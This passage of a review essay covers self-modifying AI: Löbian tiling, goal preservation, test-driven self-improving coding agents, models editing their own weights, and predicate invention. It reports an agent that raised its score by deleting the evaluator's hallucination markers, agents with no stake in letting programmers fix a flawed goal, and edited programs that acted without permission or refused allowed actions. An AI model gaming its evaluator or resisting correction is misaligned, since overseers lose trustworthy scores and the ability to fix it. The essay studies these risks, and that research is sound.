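This drawback seems small in practice. One short rule generates all the axioms, so engineers could easily start at T with the index one million, and a proof about a boiler would rarely need the extra strength. But each successor can prove less than the agent that built it, an odd requirement for an improvement, and the series still ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two endless sequences of agents. According to Weaver, each agent in these sequences can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

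Too much self-trust leads to a different error. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, showed in a formal model that simple approaches either fail to justify obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever. They called the second problem the procrastination paradox. Suppose the boiler program has to test the relief valve once, on any day, and may wait if it can prove that tomorrow's version will ensure the test takes place. Tomorrow's version follows the same rule, so it also waits. Every delay comes with an apparent proof, so the program never tests the valve.

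Some proof-based agents avoid both problems if their environment is simple enough. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, proved that certain agents can approve successors similar to themselves when the environment has a specific causal structure and the agent can prove some basic properties of it. Weaver suggests that his approach might require limits on which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Such a machine could still improve its solver, but perhaps not the part that decides whether a proof is acceptable.

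Another possibility is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem needs self-referential sentences and a few conditions on what "T proves" means. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge satisfy those conditions. In these logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this. If self-referential sentences are added, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones, so the logic is inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to give up one of the conditions or some self-reference, so it loses inferences that people normally take for granted.

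### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and it does not hold in the same form for an agent that only assigns probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues used this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They showed that a probability assignment P can describe itself almost perfectly. For every statement φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

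If P gives φ a probability of 0.7, it gives probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or even between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not give probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.7, and this leeway prevents a contradiction. Take a sentence G that means "P gives this sentence a probability below 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, P would give probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would give probability 1 to that fact, and therefore probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is exactly 1/2, and P then gives probability 1/2 to the statement that P(G) is just below 1/2.

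This principle, called probabilistic reflection, avoids the paradox, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that the system is not computationally feasible. An agent has no way to calculate the probabilities, so it cannot base its decisions on them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, which a computer can carry out at least in principle, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as it computes for longer. The paper compares the method to a stock market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the statement's current probability. A price of 10 cents would be reasonable for "the trillionth digit of π is 7" until someone calculates the digit. A logical inductor is a market in which no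 trading strategy that runs reasonably fast and risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits.

This condition has many consequences. Prices must eventually reflect any pattern in the truth of statements that is simple enough for a trader to bet on, often long before anyone can verify the individual statements. Prices of statements about the market's own current prices also become accurate. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the same researchers write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". An agent that reasons this way does not need a proof that its future conclusions are true, because it can expect them to be better than its present ones.

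But most of these guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and his colleagues point out that the early prices can be almost anything, which is a serious weakness for a program that has to decide whether to make its first rewrite. The method also specifies only what to believe, so the program needs a separate rule for choosing actions.

### Decision rules that an agent would keep

Even an agent with perfect beliefs and a fixed goal may want to replace its decision rule. Demski and colleagues use an example in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to earn $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only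 what can still happen refuses. Before the toss, that agent would therefore prefer to rewrite itself into one that pays, even though both versions have making money as their only goal.

Updateless decision theory recommends the action that the agent would have committed to before it learned anything about its situation, so the agent pays. Demski and his colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that follows the theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent does not have to know what it will do later, only that it will choose by the same rule, which satisfies the Vingean principle.

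The assumptions are strong. The environment must reward the agent only for what it does, not for how it thinks. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and his colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present the proofs as preliminary sketches and call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe".

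*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later and apparently unreviewed manuscript, claims to weaken the chess-like assumption. In its model, the agent's estimates can be wrong as long as the errors shrink to zero on average as it learns. Without further structural assumptions, the agent has to explore its environment to reach the best possible policy, which could be dangerous if it controls a boiler. In *seeking collaborators*, a discussion of Demski's research, a reply apparently by Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because the probabilistic results seem strong enough. He may be right, but so far these results replace an impossible proof with assumptions that no real agent satisfies.

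### Whether goals survive

An agent that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that choose, at every step, both an action and the utility function they will have next. Whether such an agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. It can score each future stage with the function it will have by then, or score all of them with its present function:

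V(future) = u₁(h₁) + u₂(h₂) + u₃(h₃) + …
V(present) = u₀(h₁) + u₀(h₂) + u₀(h₃) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the events up to each stage, u₀ is the present function, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the functions the agent will have later. (The formulas leave out discounting, which gives later stages less weight.)

Imagine a delivery program that gets one point for each parcel it delivers and can deliver eight a day. It could replace its utility function with one that gives 100 points a day whatever happens, after which it would have no reason to deliver anything. Everitt and his colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would evaluate the two options as follows:

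| Agent | How it scores tomorrow | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By tomorrow's function | 8 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By today's function, assuming its behaviour will not change | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By today's function, allowing for the change in its behaviour | 8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may replace its function by accident and then stop performing well by the original one. The realistic agent keeps its original function. Everitt and his colleagues prove that all optimal policies of a realistic agent are essentially non-modifying, which means that any changes it makes leave its behaviour as good as before, judged by the original function.

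This strengthened an earlier result by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges changes by its current one and requires a strict improvement. Everitt and his colleagues note that Hibbard established only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, so other optimal policies might still modify it. Schmidhuber makes the same claim for the Gödel machine, which can change its utility function only if it proves the change useful according to its current one.

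The agent's present goals survive only under several assumptions. The agent must correctly predict how a new function would change its behaviour. It must not be rewarded for having a different function. If a rival company promised to deliver twenty parcels a day in return for the rewrite, accepting would score higher under the delivery program's present function. Only the agent's own choices may alter the function, which rules out hardware faults and outside tampering. The terms in the function, such as "parcel", must keep referring to the same things even when the agent's picture of the world changes.

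The agent must also choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that if the agent sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best one, the damage can grow exponentially. One of those actions may be a rewrite that makes the successor a little more careless, and the successor then makes worse rewrites.

People don't always want an agent to preserve its goals. A realistic agent has the same reason to keep a mistaken utility function as a good one. If the programmers later noticed that they should have counted only undamaged parcels, the agent would gain nothing, as measured by its current function, from letting them correct the mistake. The theorem guarantees only that the agent keeps the utility function it was given, which matches the programmers' intention only if they specified it correctly the first time.

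### Proofs and tests

Most systems that change themselves today prove nothing about the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, tests modified versions of its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, presents its system as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine, but that system relies on performance in coding benchmarks.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) raised a more basic objection to agents that act only on proofs. AI became successful when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. A proof about the outside world also has to start from assumed probabilities, such as how reliable the agent's memory is, so he considers its conclusion no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

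Hibbard is right about claims such as "this rewrite will increase future reward". But he accepts that proofs in pure mathematics need no observations, and some useful claims about a successor are close to pure mathematics. For example, "the new program never acts unless its checker approves" is a claim about the program's text, so people can prove it without observing the world. As with containment, such proofs do not cover faulty hardware and are hard to find for large trained networks, but Löb's theorem causes neither problem.

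Defenders of the theoretical work reply that testing is also incomplete. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough to show that a highly capable system will keep working as intended in use. A finite number of tests cannot show with certainty how a system will behave on untested inputs, and a successor may meet situations that its testers could not create.

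Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, made part of this reply precise. They consider any automatic gate that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite, whether it uses tests, proofs or another AI model. They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, by applying the argument behind Rice's theorem to a rewrite that runs the gate on its own code. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time, because a computer could work through all the possible choices and calculate which answer is more likely.

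A gate that uses tests can accept good rewrites that nobody can prove are improvements, but it may also accept some bad ones. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be right every time if "improvement" means only a higher score on a limited evaluation and the number of proposals is also limited, because it can run the evaluation on each one. But the program's real quality may fall while its score rises. Suppose each rewrite corrects the program's answer to one tested input and spoils its answers to two untested ones. After fifty rewrites, the program answers fifty more tested inputs correctly, but fifty fewer inputs overall.

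## Self-modification justified by testing

Most systems that rewrite themselves today accept a change because the changed version did well in a test. They usually repeat the same cycle:

1. The program proposes a change to itself and writes the code for it.
2. The changed version attempts a set of tasks.
3. An evaluator scores the results.
4. A selection rule decides whether to keep the changed version and which version will make the next change.

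Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because the program never has to prove that its own reasoning is reliable. But the quality of the tasks and the scoring limits how well the cycle works, and people usually choose both before it starts.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this cycle to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary code that gives it instructions and tools. The system could rewrite that code but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

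The system keeps an archive, which at first contains only this agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children. In simplified form, an agent's chance of being the parent is proportional to

score / (1 + number of children)

By this formula, an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children is four times as likely to become the parent as one that solves 50% and has nine children.

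The parent agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code as an ordinary programming task. The child then attempts 10 test tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The more promising agents go on to longer tests.

On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in Python, the best agent solved 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but part of that higher score was probably luck, because a search through 80 agents tends to favour any that happen to do well on the tasks it uses.

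Tests under new conditions are better evidence that the agents really improved. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. When the researchers replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

The changes were fairly ordinary. The system let its agents view a file by line and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. It also had them make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best one. Nobody had specified these features, but a programmer can read the code and see why they help.

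The researchers also ran the system with parts of it disabled. When the first agent made all the changes, so that improved agents never worked on their successors, progress soon tapered off. When the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

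An agent's own score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent's whole line of descendants to account for this. The survey also covers Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code while running.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up, such as the result of a test it never ran. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect hallucination, which did not stop the hallucination itself. This was clearly unwanted but not hard to understand, because the system records every change to the code.

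### Changing the part that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine turns test results into an instruction for the next change, using a method that people designed for coding and that the system cannot alter. The system also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for programming tasks, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry may be no better at editing its own code.

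*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

The researchers ran the system five times for each experiment and reported the median score on test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | First program | Best program | Comparison |
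|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630, a reviewing agent from earlier work |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, a standard reward function |

In the paper review task, the program predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. The first program scored zero because it did not answer in the required format. Random guesses in that format would score about 0.5, so the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 greatly overstates how much the system learned about judging papers.

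In robot reward design, the program writes a scoring formula from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. During the search, the formula had to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the program had to write a new formula to get the robot's body as high as possible. The best hyperagents nearly always wrote formulas that made the robot jump, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand for these tasks often wrote formulas that only made it stand tall.

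That customised version scored 0.590 in paper review and 0.348 in robot reward design. Hyperagents scored higher on both, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their clearer advantage is that nobody had to customise them for each task.

The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For 50 rounds, the meta agent could change the task agent but not itself. The score rose by 0.630 with both evolved parts and by 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent. It rose by 0.100 with only the evolved task agent and did not rise when neither part had evolved.

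So almost everything useful that they transferred was in the meta agent. But the first program again started at zero because of its output format, and part of the evolved meta agent's advantage may be that it could fix this. When the meta agents could also change themselves and had 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, which was also not a significant difference. Earlier experience seems to have given them a head start, but it is unclear whether it helped them reach a higher final score.

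The meta agents' additions included code to track scores from one generation to the next and a memory for notes, which nobody had told the program to keep. One note recorded that a change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers and had lowered its accuracy to 52%. Another described stricter rules to correct this.

The researchers acknowledge that their results do not yet show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring methods stayed the same, and so did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

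*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes the task scores from the cycle. Its system, ELITE, makes several different changes to copies of the same agent. A language model then reads all the copies' code and combines the changes that seem to work well together. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes mechanical checks, such as whether it runs and can still use its tools.

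On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the share of solved tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but ELITE was 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second. A language model's judgement of code can apparently replace much of the testing, at least for programming. But when Ren and colleagues removed the mechanical filter, performance collapsed, and they still needed the benchmark afterwards to find out whether ELITE had improved anything.

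### Models that edit their own weights

All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. By contrast, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and ordinary training then adjusts the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model changed its weights directly, with training disabled.

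The experiments used Qwen3.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The main results concern the version with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its own weights, graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a Python workspace. It could run an edited copy of itself to see what a change did. The surrounding software tested each edit once before submission, on practice problems the model could not see. The model could then submit the edit or withdraw it.

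In eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems, each answered eight times. The other two edits gained 4.0 points and 0.5 points, the latter not significant.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the sessions, because each submitted edit was better than the last. But if the sessions were independent, three different gains would come in ascending order by chance one time in six.

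The best edit added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of a certain type. The model could use at most 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and an answer counted as wrong if the model was still thinking when it reached that limit. After the edit, fewer answers reached the limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit may therefore have improved the model's ability to finish its answers more than its ability to do mathematics.

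An earlier session, without the software's test on hidden problems, shows how the model could choose an edit. It compared its internal state at layer 8 on 20 answers that it had finished and 20 that it had not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u, scaled to length 1. The model then changed two of the layer's weight matrices by the rule

W ← W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

This shrinks the component of the matrix's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. If u points along the first axis, for example, an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4). The edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

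The researchers also gave the model a damaged copy of itself, in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with random noise. The copy solved none of the test problems. The model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but did the same to 19 undamaged matrices. This raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The model's tests correctly showed that the edit as a whole was an improvement, but not that much of it was harmful.

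The smaller models did much worse. The version with 9 billion weights tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect that it was losing the ability to solve the others. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The study has not been peer reviewed. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a Rio Times article from an automated newsroom, reported on 26 November that it had found no independent replication.

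Zhang and Li (2026) obtained a related result with a different model and method in *Recursive Self-Editing*. In each generation, the model wrote eight possible edits to its weights. The software tested them on 500 hidden problems and applied the best one if it was an improvement. The edited model then wrote the next edits, so successful edits accumulated, unlike in the other study.

Over five generations, accuracy on the problems used for selection rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, although the fifth generation brought no improvement. On 500 separate problems it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no margin of error, which readers need to judge such a small gain. Their result makes it more plausible that models can usefully edit their own weights, but it does not replicate the larger gain Fan and colleagues reported.

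### Failures that survive later changes

Testing can reveal that a program has become unsafe without stopping anyone from using it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with programs that need permission for certain actions. Language models repeatedly edited these programs, often to make them cheaper to run.

In one example, a program checks for permission before every protected action. To save time, an edited version stores the result and checks again only when the version number of its access token changes. The edited version passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permission, which depends on a grant held by someone else. If that person loses the grant, the program loses its permission too, but the version number stays the same. The edited program therefore keeps acting without permission, whereas the original would detect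 the loss at its next check.

The main experiment followed 48 series of edits, using the selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, OpenEvolve. After eight rounds, the researchers introduced a new permission rule of this type, along with tests for it. In 22 of the 48 series, selection by the old scores kept the same unsafe program in first place until round 100, although the archive always contained a correct alternative. The old scores were accurate, but the tests behind them no longer covered everything the program had to do.

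When the researchers instead selected programs by the current tests, none of the 48 was unsafe on those tests, but six were unsafe on separate tests that combined events in new ways.

All 22 persistent failures came from programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited. In a related experiment, programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by refusing actions they were allowed to take. A program that refuses everything never acts without permission, so the researchers also measured whether each program completed its permitted work.

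A failure can also persist when the tests are up to date. Many systems keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair the same 42 unsafe programs, with two attempts per program. Both attempts failed in 14 cases, six for GPT and eight for Claude. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety.

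Repairs also worked better when models started from the original code. Three other models worked on the 42 unsafe programs for six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the current, faulty code, compared with one when they had edited the original. The size of the effect varied between models. Models that start from a faulty version may make small patches that leave its underlying assumption in place.

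Systems could select versions safely and still improve. In a longer experiment, systems that tested fully, or returned only to versions that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing. But these experiments began with a correct program and assumed that the tests were correct, and few real projects have both. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solved only a fifth of its tasks, so returning to it would mean losing almost everything the system had gained.

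### What the systems could not change

The designers of each system decided in advance which parts it could change:

| System | What people wrote | What the system could change | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A simple first agent, the archive rule and the method for proposing changes | The agent's code, including its prompts and tools | The language model, the evaluator, the archive rule and its permissions |
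| Hyperagents | A simple first program and the archive rule | The task agent and the meta agent | The language model, the evaluator, its permissions and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| ELITE | The first agent, the cycle and the mechanical checks | The agent's code | The language model, the checks and the limits on what it may edit |
| Fan and colleagues' system | The tools and rules of each session | Most of the model's weights | The input and output layers, the test on hidden problems and the ban on training |
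| Zhang and Li's system | The editing tools and the selection rule | The model's weights, within limits on the size of each edit | The hidden problems, the selection rule and those limits |

Some part of a self-modifying system always stays fixed, even if it is only the processor. But a processor does not distinguish harmful programs from useful ones. People have built what they want from the system into its evaluator, selection rule and permissions, so a system that can change these parts can remove those requirements.

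The evaluator is the most obvious example. A system that tries to raise its score and can rewrite the evaluator may find that the easiest way is to weaken the test, much as the hedonistic agent in the delivery example replaced its utility function. To prevent this, designers have to protect the evaluator's inputs as well as its code. The agent that removed the hallucination markers left the evaluator unchanged but altered the records it relied on. The 9-billion-weight model could choose which problems to test itself on, even though it could not change how its answers were graded.

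In the experiment with the damaged copy, Fan and colleagues report that the model never opened the files containing its undamaged weights, but they had not blocked access to those files. The session's records are good evidence of what the model did, but they do not establish what it would do in another session or after another edit.

If the underlying language model can also change, a single edit may affect everything the system does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine might rewrite its own training script and produce a new model. People can read a new file-editing tool line by line, but they cannot check a newly trained model this way. Even a short weight edit, such as adding 0.5 to a setting, can be hard to interpret, because people cannot tell from the edit how the model will behave on a new type of problem.

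A rule that the system cannot change can still be a bad one. In the permissions experiment, the unsafe programs survived because the selection rule kept using old scores. The program should not be able to weaken such a rule, but people must be able to update it when their requirements change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could contain an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can stop it. This would help only if someone outside the system kept that part's standards up to date.

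Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that another model creates before anyone uses it. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, which a small team could probably review. *Hyperagents* warns that future systems may change much faster than people can audit them. People would then have to leave most of the checking to other programs, which would need their own evaluators.

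## New concepts defined by symbolic programs

A program can rewrite much of its own code and still describe its task using only terms that people chose. Samuel's checkers program chose among features and changed their weights, but Samuel supplied all 38 of them. A symbol is invented if the program formed it itself and neither the designers nor the input supplied it.

To invent a symbol, a program must produce a new name and make it stand for something. Lisp's `gensym` function returns a name that nothing else in the program uses, such as `G0042`. Programs that write other programs use it to avoid giving two things the same name. The name stands for nothing until some code gives it a use.

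A program can also name an expression it already contains. If a billing program contains `price × 1.2` in nine places, a tool that tidies code could define `t` as `price × 1.2` and write `t` in all nine. The program becomes shorter but gives the same answers. Other new terms allow rules that also cover unfamiliar cases. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) gives two examples from science: Galileo's invention of acceleration and Joule's invention of thermal energy.

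A program invents a symbol only if it determines what the symbol stands for and uses it in further expressions. An abbreviation can qualify, although it may not be very useful.

### Learning "grandparent"

In inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning, a program receives facts and examples and produces logical rules that account for the examples. A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation, such as *father* in father(a, b), which means a is the father of b. Researchers call creating new predicates "predicate invention".

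Their standard example is learning "grandparent" from facts about fathers and mothers. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), the program receives eight facts about nine people. Person i is the mother of a, who is the father of b and c. Person b is the father of d and e, c is the mother of f and g, and f is the mother of h.

The program also receives the seven pairs of grandparent and grandchild, which are i–b, i–c, a–d, a–e, a–f, a–g and c–h. All other pairs are negative examples. With only the supplied predicates, a correct definition needs four rules, or clauses:

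```
grandparent(A, B) if father(A, C) and father(C, B)
grandparent(A, B) if father(A, C) and mother(C, B)
grandparent(A, B) if mother(A, C) and father(C, B)
grandparent(A, B) if mother(A, C) and mother(C, B)
```

With an invented predicate, p1, three are enough:

```
grandparent(A, B) if p1(A, C) and p1(C, B)
p1(A, B) if father(A, B)
p1(A, B) if mother(A, B)
```

People would call p1 "parent". It shortens the definition from 12 literals to 7, where a literal is one use of a predicate in a clause. Without p1, "great-grandparent" takes 32 literals, four for each of the eight combinations of fathers and mothers. With p1, it takes 8, four in one clause and four in the same two short clauses. In general, a relation that spans n generations takes 2ⁿ(n + 1) literals without p1 and n + 5 with it.

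*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) treats the two definitions of "grandparent" as equivalent because they have the same logical consequences for that predicate. With all seven examples, p1 is therefore only an abbreviation. But c and h are the only pair of the seven linked through a mother's mother. If the program had no information about that pair, three of the four long clauses would cover the other six pairs with 9 literals, but would not count c as h's grandparent. The definition with p1 would cover the same six pairs with 7 literals and would correctly count c as h's grandparent.

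This answer is a guess that happens to be right, and it would be wrong if the examples came from an inheritance law that excluded the mother's mother. But short definitions are often good guesses. *Turning 30* (2020), a review of the field, reports that predicate invention makes programs smaller, which reduces the number of examples a learner needs and improves its predictions. There are fewer short programs than long ones, so a learner that looks for a short one has fewer candidates to rule out.

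The examples determine what "grandparent" must mean, but they neither require nor forbid p1, the predicate for "parent", so in that sense p1 is unspecified. It is also easy to understand and useful to anyone who wants a short definition.

### Two ways to find the missing predicate

In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine introduced a method of predicate invention that runs deduction backwards. Ordinary deduction can start from a general clause and derive more specific ones by replacing a predicate with its definition. The reverse method starts from specific clauses and looks for a predicate that could have produced them. In the family example it could work as follows:

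1. The first two long clauses both contain father(A, C). They differ only in that one ends with father(C, B) and the other with mother(C, B).
2. The program puts a new predicate, p1(C, B), where they differ. The differing parts become its definition, so p1 holds for fathers and for mothers.
3. The other two long clauses differ in the same way, so p1 fits there too.
4. This leaves two clauses that differ only in whether they begin with father(A, C) or mother(A, C). Replacing these with p1(A, C) gives the final definition.

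Meta-interpretive learning, which Muggleton and other colleagues set out in a 2015 paper, uses templates called metarules. Two are enough for this example:

```
P(A, B) if Q(A, C) and R(C, B)
P(A, B) if Q(A, B)
```

P, Q and R are blanks for predicates, which the program fills in as it tries to prove each example. To prove grandparent(a, d), it can use the longer template with "grandparent" for P and a new predicate, p1, for both Q and R. It then has to prove p1(a, b) and p1(b, d), and can add the clause "p1(A, B) if father(A, B)" from the shorter template to prove both. Proving grandparent(i, b) requires proving p1(i, a), so the program adds the clause for mothers. These three clauses account for every other example. Metagol, the main implementation, tries programs with fewer clauses first, so it reaches this definition before the one with four.

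*Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) reports that meta-interpretive learning invented the parent relation in this way, and notes that popular earlier systems such as FOIL, Progol and ALEPH could not invent predicates. The metarules make the search manageable by greatly limiting the possible programs, but they also give the learner considerable help. The designers supplied the structure of "grandparent" in the longer template, which already describes a chain of two relations, but they did not supply the idea of grouping fathers with mothers.

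Cropper and Morel's system, POPPI, uses failures to limit the search. When a candidate program gives a wrong answer, it derives constraints that exclude other programs bound to fail for the same reason. For instance, if a definition of "grandparent" covers too few pairs, any stricter version will also cover too few.

Some systems solve the same problem without inventing anything. The learner in *ANDRE* (2026) produces the four long clauses. In a family-tree example from *Efficient predicate invention using shared "NeMuS"* (2019), the user tells the program in advance that "father or mother" defines "parent", and the program uses this predicate to learn "ancestor". In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, the designers provided an empty predicate called pred1, and the program found its definition by adjusting numerical weights on possible clauses.

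| Symbol | Who chose the name? | Who settled what it stands for? | Invented by the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature in Samuel's checkers program | Samuel | Samuel | no |
| A fresh name from `gensym` | the program | nobody yet | no |
| "Parent" in the NeMuS example | the user | the user | no |
| pred1 | the designers | the program | yes |
| p1 in meta-interpretive learning | the program | the program | yes |

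Although the designers decided that pred1 would relate two things, it can still count as invented because they left open which two. Its name is also arbitrary, since renaming it "parent" or "xyz" would not change any answer.

An invented predicate is more than an abbreviation if its definition is recursive. *Inductive logic programming at 30* discusses a program that removes the last item from every list inside a larger list, turning [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5]] into [[1, 2], [4]]. A harder version also removes the last inner list, leaving 1, 2. The program can do both with an invented predicate for "remove the last item", which it applies to each inner list and then to the outer one. This predicate may have to call itself to work on lists of any length. Replacing its name with its definition would then put the name back into the program, so substitution can never eliminate it.

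### DreamCoder

Predicate invention usually serves one task at a time. *DreamCoder* (2020), by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, describes a system that collects useful functions from many tasks and adds them to its programming language. Researchers call this library learning. The system repeats three phases:

1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks it has received. A neural network predicts which functions each solution is likely to need.
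2. In one "sleep" phase, it looks for patterns that its solutions have in common and turns them into new functions.
3. In the other, it trains the neural network on "fantasy" programs, which it generates at random from the enlarged language.

The second phase depends on compression. In simplified form, the system looks for the library L with the lowest value of

cost(L) = size of L + total size of the shortest known solutions written with L

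Suppose a six-symbol expression occurs in five solutions, taking up 30 symbols in total. If the system turns it into a function, it needs six symbols for the definition and one for each use, or 11 altogether. If the expression occurs only once, a function would take seven symbols instead of six, so the system doesn't create one. The actual objective measures size by probability, so common functions add less to the total than rare ones.

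Solutions can share a pattern that isn't visible in their text. The expressions 3 + 3 and 8 + 8 have only a plus sign in common, but both apply the function "add a number to itself", so the system also checks other ways of writing each solution.

*DreamCoder* describes a system applied in eight domains, including list processing. For lists, the system began with basic operations such as applying a function to every item. It built a function that keeps only the items that pass a test, used it to build one that finds the largest item, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list with a short program that finds the nth largest item for each n, although nobody had supplied "nth largest" as a function.

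Because these functions are ordinary code, people can read them and work out what they do. This gets harder as the functions build on other invented functions, and they don't come with helpful names. The designers' intentions also influence the process throughout, because the designers choose the tasks, the starting functions and the rule that a pattern is worth keeping if it saves space.

### AM

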